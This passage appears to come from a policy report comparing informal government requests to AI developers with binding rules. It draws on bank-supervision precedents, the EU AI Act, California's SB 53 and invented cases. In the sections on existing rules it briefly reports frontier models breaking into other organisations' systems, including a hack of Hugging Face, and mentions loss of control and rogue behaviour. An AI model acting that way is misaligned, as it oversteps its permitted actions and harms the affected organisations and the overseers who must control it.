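Jerome Powell's presence lent weight to the April bank meeting because he was plainly no ally of the president. In January he had accused the administration of threatening him with prosecution because the Fed would not set interest rates to suit Trump. If a Fed chair regularly appears beside the Treasury secretary to support requests to technology companies, bankers will learn less from the chair's presence, and they may begin to doubt the Fed's independence on interest rates too. One meeting within the Fed's remit probably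 did the Fed little harm, and Powell would have found it hard to justify staying away from a warning about bank security.

The dispute over "reputation risk" is the closest American precedent for the complaints about AI. Reputation risk is the danger that a bank will lose customers or investors because of bad publicity. Bank examiners used to consider it, and critics argued that this let them press a bank to drop almost any unpopular customer, such as a payday lender, a gun dealer or a cryptocurrency company, without finding that anyone had broken a rule.

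In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sent some banks letters asking them to pause their cryptocurrency business. The public saw the letters only after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, backed a freedom of information lawsuit. The FDIC's concern was reasonable, since two banks with many cryptocurrency clients failed in March 2023. But its inspector general found that the agency had set no timeframe for replying to the banks and had not told them what would end the review. A request to pause can therefore work as a ban even if nobody has decided to impose one.

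The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stopped examining banks for reputation risk in March 2025, and the Fed followed in June. In August, Trump ordered regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a binding rule in October, and the Fed proposed its own in February 2026. Under the October proposal, examiners could not criticise a bank over reputation risk, even informally, or encourage it to close an account because of the customer's political views or lawful but disfavoured business. By including encouragement, the regulators accepted that officials can do harm without giving an order. A few months later, other parts of the same administration were asking AI developers to hold back lawful products.

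The proposal removes one bad reason for making informal requests but does not otherwise restrict them. Officials can also press banks to keep customers. Trump's August order told regulators to look for banks that had closed accounts for political reasons and to penalise them where appropriate, so a cautious bank may now keep a customer it would rather drop.

The dispute has also shown how hard it can be to assign blame. Trump sued JPMorgan Chase in January 2026, claiming it had closed his accounts for political reasons. The bank denied this and said regulators' expectations often lead it to close accounts. Regulators have generally replied that banks choose their own customers. Without a record of what the examiners said, outsiders cannot tell how much of each closure was the bank's own choice.

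### Who holds which view on AI

Most commentators on the events of 2026 want Congress to act, but they disagree about whether a law should let officials stop a release.

Free-market critics fear that power most. Londoño opposes a formal approval system for AI but considers the informal one worse, because an established agency has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. He calls the current process "obscure, untraceable, and essentially undisputable" and wants a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) describes companies as nominally free to release their models but increasingly dependent on meeting standards set in secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote that the government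 "should not hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" (quoted by the Al Habtoor Research Centre).

Others want a statute because they think officials need the power to stop a dangerous model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He proposes giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule it. To illustrate the present danger, he imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but the public cannot rule it out while the list of partners is secret.

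No regulator could have made Anthropic hold Mythos back, so Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls for regulators who can test a model and pause its release when it crosses a threshold set in advance. The article appeared in April, before the White House's objection to wider access was known. The five senators also want a statute, partly because they fear that customers who cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American model will choose a Chinese one. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, supported formal review of the largest models with procedures that are hard to abuse, but did not expect this government to produce it.

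Some who ask for legislation have a stake in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay alongside the company's legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and a large developer can meet such requirements more easily than a small one. Ball wants a law that constrains both the industry and the government. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to work on frontier AI policy. He thinks politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair, such as whether a company may secretly give some users worse answers, but bad at judging how serious a jailbreak is, especially within a day and about a company they dislike. He would leave that judgement to competing private bodies that public authorities oversee.

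Defenders of voluntary coordination mostly defend an orderly version of it. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) a few days after Trump called off the first signing of his executive order. They admitted that a voluntary review would delay participating developers, and that officials who help choose trusted partners can pick winners. They thought these drawbacks acceptable, but objected to Trump dropping the plan after a few last-minute calls. Frazier and Ball had earlier proposed a voluntary period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models, and in a Lawfare conversation they discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority for compulsory vetting. Trump signed the order a week after the article, but the framework is secret, so only the companies inside it can see the orderly process that Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted.

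The blogger karpf makes the broadest case for informality. The EU took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law, while regulators responded to Mythos within days. Bank supervisors have coordinated for decades through the Basel accords, which are not binding until national authorities write them into their own rules. karpf's other main example, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is less convincing, because governments signed that treaty in 1987 and the chemical maker DuPont agreed to stop production only in 1988. karpf also raises a serious objection to the whole case, which is that bank supervisors can agree on a measurable quantity, the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, but nobody has an equivalent number for whether a model is safe enough. Informal coordination also cannot restrain a developer who doesn't care whether regulators approve.

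### Remedies and their costs

Officials could adopt each of these remedies without a new law, although a law would make them harder to abandon.

| Remedy | Complaints it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of requests | No record, blame | Tells attackers and investors that a developer has something dangerous |
| Written reasons | No reasons, blame | Takes a few hours, and lawyers may make the reasons vague |
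| Delayed publication | No reasons, absent parties | Reasons appear too late to change the decision |
| Expiry date | No appeal | A reluctant firm can wait it out, and officials may ask for longer than they need |
| Report to legislators | Absent parties, blame | More people can leak, and legislators who promise secrecy cannot tell voters |
| Independent reviewer | No appeal, unequal treatment | Needs expert staff with security clearance, and a government can dismiss them |

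For decades, a British committee of officials and journalists has published notices that ask editors not to report certain military and intelligence details. Editors may ignore them, and anyone can read the standing notices online because they describe categories of information and contain no secrets. Officials could publish a similar standing notice on AI that lists the capabilities likely to prompt a request, so that developers know what to expect before a launch.

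An independent reviewer of informal requests to AI developers would need a fixed term and some protection from dismissal, which probably means legislation. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its Democratic members.

A log will also be incomplete if officials can avoid it by calling a request "information". A contact should count as a request if the official hoped the company would do something differently. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose records for AI developers' own decisions, and much of their design would suit officials. Each record names the person who decided and gives a reason and a time limit for anything withheld. "Classification applies to the content, never to the existence of the record," they write. They also warn that if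 a record cannot change anything, it makes people explain themselves without holding them accountable.

### A request that must stay secret for 60 days

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can take over a type of pump controller that many water companies use. The manufacturer needs about 60 days to supply a fix, and naming the controller before then would help attackers. Officials want the developer to wait.

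1. **Day 0:** The official telephones the developer and sends a one-page note the same evening. It gives the official's name and office, the request, the reason, the event that would end it, and an expiry date of day 30. It also states that the company may refuse. The developer adds its planned launch date and any objections.
2. **Day 1:** The official sends the note to the reviewer and to the leaders of two congressional committees, and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. If anyone later changes a word of the note, the code will no longer match. The note should contain a long random number, so that outsiders cannot guess the text and check their guess against the code.
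3. **Day 3:** The public log gains an entry: a named office has asked a developer to delay a model until day 30 because of a danger to infrastructure, the reviewer has the reasons, and the full note is due on day 60.
4. **Day 14:** The reviewer checks that the manufacturer is working on the repair and that no public model can already do the same thing. If the developer wants a shorter delay, it can ask the reviewer for an opinion, and the official has three days to respond in writing.
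5. **Day 30:** The request lapses unless the official renews it, once, and writes down why the first 30 days were not enough.
6. **Day 60:** The official publishes the note, any renewal and the reviewer's opinions. If many water companies have not yet installed the repair, the reviewer may hide the technical details for up to 30 more days, but nothing else.

The entry on day 3 is the riskiest part. There are so few frontier developers that readers will guess which one the entry is about, which may attract hackers or, if the company is listed, move its share price. Waiting until day 60 to publish the entry would avoid this, but the water companies and the developer's customers would learn of the request only after it had ended. An early entry without the company's name seems better unless the developer is already under attack.

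The procedure costs little compared with a delay. In the example in "Judging whether a request will be obeyed", a four-week delay cost the developer $50 million in sales, or $12.5 million a week. If the reviewer shortened one requested delay in ten by a week, the average saving would be $1.25 million per request, far more than the cost of a few days of the reviewer's time.

If officials had handled the GPT-5.6 request this way, the log entry would have appeared while OpenAI was still waiting, and the full note in late August. Conner and Londoño could then have argued about the government's actual reasons, and outsiders would know whether officials had approved customers one by one.

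An official could still call a developer and not log it, so the developer should be able to send its own note to the reviewer, who would notice that the log had no matching entry. But a developer that wants the government's goodwill for its next launch may prefer to keep quiet, so this check is reliable only if Congress requires both sides to report.

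## Choosing between a request and a rule

The European Union and California had binding rules for frontier developers by the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Neither set of rules clearly covered the break-ins. An official choosing between a request and a rule should therefore compare the request with how rules have worked so far, including their gaps and delays.

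### What the existing rules require

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The first draft had no provisions for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched 19 months later, so legislators added provisions for them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those provisions on 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

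Under the Act, the developer of a very capable model must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any "systemic risk" found, and report serious incidents. The developer does not need approval before a launch. Just Security points out that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk, so each company decides how much is acceptable. An official code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its obligations.

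The summer's break-ins gave the Commission its first enforcement test. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. These were requests in name only, because the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect answers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

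The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Lawyers have questioned this, and the Commission may find that its rules do not cover the incidents it most wants to investigate.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people could die. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue. The law therefore makes a company's published promise enforceable,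 unlike the White House accord of 29 September.

Before passing SB 53, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In the final text, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That probably explains why the law did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a gap that its author, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, told an audience on 30 September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in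 *Rob Bonta*). He seems not to have brought a case under SB 53 yet.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has applied it yet. Illinois has passed one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws do not let regulators stop a release.

Congress came closest to a federal rule on the day of the White House accord. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Ted Cruz objected to the bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought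 the bill gave the board and the department too much power and wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws.

| Rule | Before a release | After an incident | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents | How much risk is acceptable, and when to launch |
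| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | What the framework promises, and when to launch |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Report in 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| Blocked Senate bill | Give the board access 45 days ahead and have a safety plan | Report in 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is at imminent risk | The launch decision, within the board's standards |

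### How the two instruments compare

| | Request | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Days | Three months from signature in California, five years from proposal in the EU |
| Reach | Firms that officials know and can call | Every firm of the kind it covers, including newcomers |
| Precision | Can fit one model or one customer, but is often vague | Clear categories that may miss a new kind of event |
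| Durability | As long as both sides want it | Until repeal, though a government can stop enforcing it |
| Ease of correction | A phone call | A new law, unless the rule contains a quicker procedure |
| Proof of compliance | Whatever the firm chooses to show | Officials can demand documents |

Rules that a president makes alone are less durable than they look. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Even well-established systems change with governments. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that US officials tightened their procedure for designating financial firms as systemically important in 2023 and proposed reversing part of the change in 2026. A request can last for decades, as Japan's window guidance did, if the authority still controls something the firms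 need.

Rules are also harder to correct than requests. Californians have known about the gap in SB 53 since the summer, but in the law's yearly review, the state's technology department can only recommend changes (McGuireWoods, 2025). The White House needed no legislative vote when it told developers in October to report rogue behaviour by their models. But it didn't define rogue behaviour or set a penalty for failing to report it.

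Whether firms obey a rule depends on the penalty. In the example from "Judging whether a request will be obeyed", a four-week delay left a developer $40 million worse off. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would be too small to make that delay worthwhile, even if the fine were certain. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the limit is $600 million, and a 7% chance of the full fine would outweigh the $40 million loss.

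### Whether requests harden into rules

Those who favor starting with requests argue that officials learn from the experience which rules are workable. Mehta proposes a reporting system for frontier AI that would begin as a voluntary pilot and "mature into a statutory regime". Firms that have already borne the cost of complying may also want a law that binds their rivals. Senator Thom Tillis told reporters that the industry could first work out which self-imposed rules it could operate within, and described the White House meeting in September as "getting the process started".

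The opposite argument is that legislators will turn to something else if they see a problem being handled informally. Speaker Mike Johnson gave this some support the same day when, asked about legislation, he pointed to the companies' "statement of principles" and did not commit to a bill. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves if it hurt their share price.

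Both effects can occur together, so an official needs to compare them. Suppose a rule would end some harm in T years, and a pledge would remove a share r of that harm immediately but delay the rule by d years. The pledge does more good than harm if

d < T × r / (1 − r)

If a rule that would end the harm is two years away and a pledge would halve the harm until then, the pledge is worth having unless it delays the rule by more than two years. If the pledge would remove only a fifth of the harm, the limit falls to six months. A longer delay would be acceptable if the rule ended only part of the harm. Officials can rarely measure these quantities, but under these assumptions, the weaker the pledge, the shorter the delay needed for it to do more harm than good.

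The case of European carmakers supports both sides, because their voluntary promise did lead to a binding rule, but the rule came eleven years later and worked better. In 1998 they promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission held off legislating. The 2008 average was about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, and the industry met it about two years early. The improvement was smaller than these figures suggest, because cars emitted much more on the road than in the official test.

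American bank capital standards also began as guidelines, which regulators published in 1981. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out an order that a small Texas bank raise its capital, because the regulator had not justified the figure. That year Congress gave regulators clear power to set minimums, both in response to the ruling and because the Latin American debt crisis had shown how thinly capitalised the largest banks were. American banks then wanted their foreign competitors held to similar standards. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors and central bankers from the leading economies, agreed on common minimums, which its members wrote into national rules by the end of 1992.

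The history of ozone-depleting chemicals gives less support to starting with requests. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new American limits became less likely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments negotiated a treaty. Governments did begin with a soft agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later and included two provisions that would suit AI. Its members can speed up the cuts on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty, which makes the rule easier to correct. They also restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so those countries gain less by undercutting members.

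Officials could measure what they wanted in all three cases. They cannot measure a model's safety, but they can count the days of testing before a launch or the hours a company takes to report an incident. Requests with measurable terms like these are the most likely to become workable rules.

The American record on AI is short and mixed. Biden's executive order followed the voluntary commitments of July 2023 within about three months, but Congress never passed a law to replace it. The September accord doesn't seem to have ended the pressure to legislate. In early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. The summer's break-ins and the Democrats' midterm victory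 probably did more to produce these bills than the accord did to prevent them.

Even the strongest of the three, the draft SAFE AI Act, would be slow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". Until then, officials would still depend on requests.

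### Britain's choice

Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on principles for AI before Britain introduces a domestic AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. On 30 November, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

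The order makes sense if British rules alone would achieve little. Most frontier developers are American, and a company could respond to a strict British law by launching later in Britain. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. But a text that both governments accept will probably be weak, and Trump opposes new rules. Labour promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, so British ministers have been postponing a law for more than two years.

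In the meantime, Britain could pass its own law requiring developers that sell a frontier model there to let the AI Security Institute test it by the day of its release. Washington might still ask developers to delay the British launch. If they did, British companies would have to wait for the model, and ministers would need to decide whether the tests were worth the delay.

### Five questions, in order

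1. **How urgent is it?** If the danger will arrive before any rule could take effect, make a request now, or use an existing legal power if the firm refuses. Then continue with the other questions, because the answers determine what should follow.
2. **How many firms must act?** Officials can telephone three developers. They cannot telephone every company that builds products on a model, and a newcomer may not know that a request exists.
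3. **Can outsiders undercut the firms that comply?** A request works only while outsiders lag behind. A rule can cover foreign firms that want to sell in the country, but not private copies of published weights.
4. **Is compliance visible?** If anyone can see whether a firm has complied, a request may be enough. Otherwise officials need the power to demand documents or inspect.
5. **How long must it last?** A request suits something that ends within weeks. Anything that should outlast the current officials, or the firm's current managers, needs a law.

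Officials should consider urgency first, because it can force a decision before they have answered the other questions, and duration last, because it determines whether the first step is enough. An official who needs both speed and permanence should make a request with an expiry date and begin drafting the rule the same week, so that the informal arrangement cannot quietly replace the rule.

### Three invented cases

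Suppose a developer tells officials on Monday that a model due for launch on Friday can break into a records system used by thousands of hospitals. A request suits this case because no rule could take effect by Friday, only one firm has to act, and anyone can see whether it launches the model. Officials should spend Tuesday testing whether older and open-weight models can do the same. If they can't, officials should ask the developer to wait until the system's supplier has repaired it, perhaps six weeks, and should put the reason and the end date in writing. If the developer refuses, the export-control power is the quickest fallback in the United States, though the June letter showed that it is a poor fit when American users pose the same danger.

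If officials want government testers to examine every frontier model before its launch, and can wait a year for this, they need a law. Few firms build frontier models today, but the next to do so may be a company that nobody has invited to a briefing. Outsiders can see that a test took place, but not whether the developer handed over its strongest version. The arrangement also has to survive elections. Officials can use the voluntary framework as a pilot if they publish it and end it on a fixed date.

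The pilot should measure how much work testing takes. If three developers each release a model every 60 days and testers have each model for 45 days, they will be working on an average of 3 × 45 / 60, or 2.25, models at once. With six developers, the average is 4.5. Legislators should fund enough testers for that workload before they make the tests compulsory, or an understaffed office will delay launches. The statute should require developers to submit models and leave the test methods to the agency, which can update them as models change.

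**A foreign open-weight release.** A Chinese developer announces that in two weeks it will publish the weights of a model that can hack about as well as Mythos. A request suits an urgent matter involving one firm, but this firm is foreign, and Washington has little to offer it or threaten it with. An American rule could stop cloud companies from hosting the model, but this would inconvenience law-abiding users without stopping criminals from running their own copies. The EU could fine the developer if it sells in Europe, but a company with small sales would owe at most €15 million, and the weights would still be public.

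The Chinese government does have power over the developer, so on the first day government officials should ask Beijing to intervene. They should expect the request to fail and, at the same time, call in the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems, then banks, hospitals and utilities. American developers can help by giving those organisations access to their best models for the two weeks, since these can probably find the same flaws as the Chinese model. After publication, officials could seek an agreement with Beijing on testing models before release, which would take far longer than two weeks and would have to bind American developers as well.
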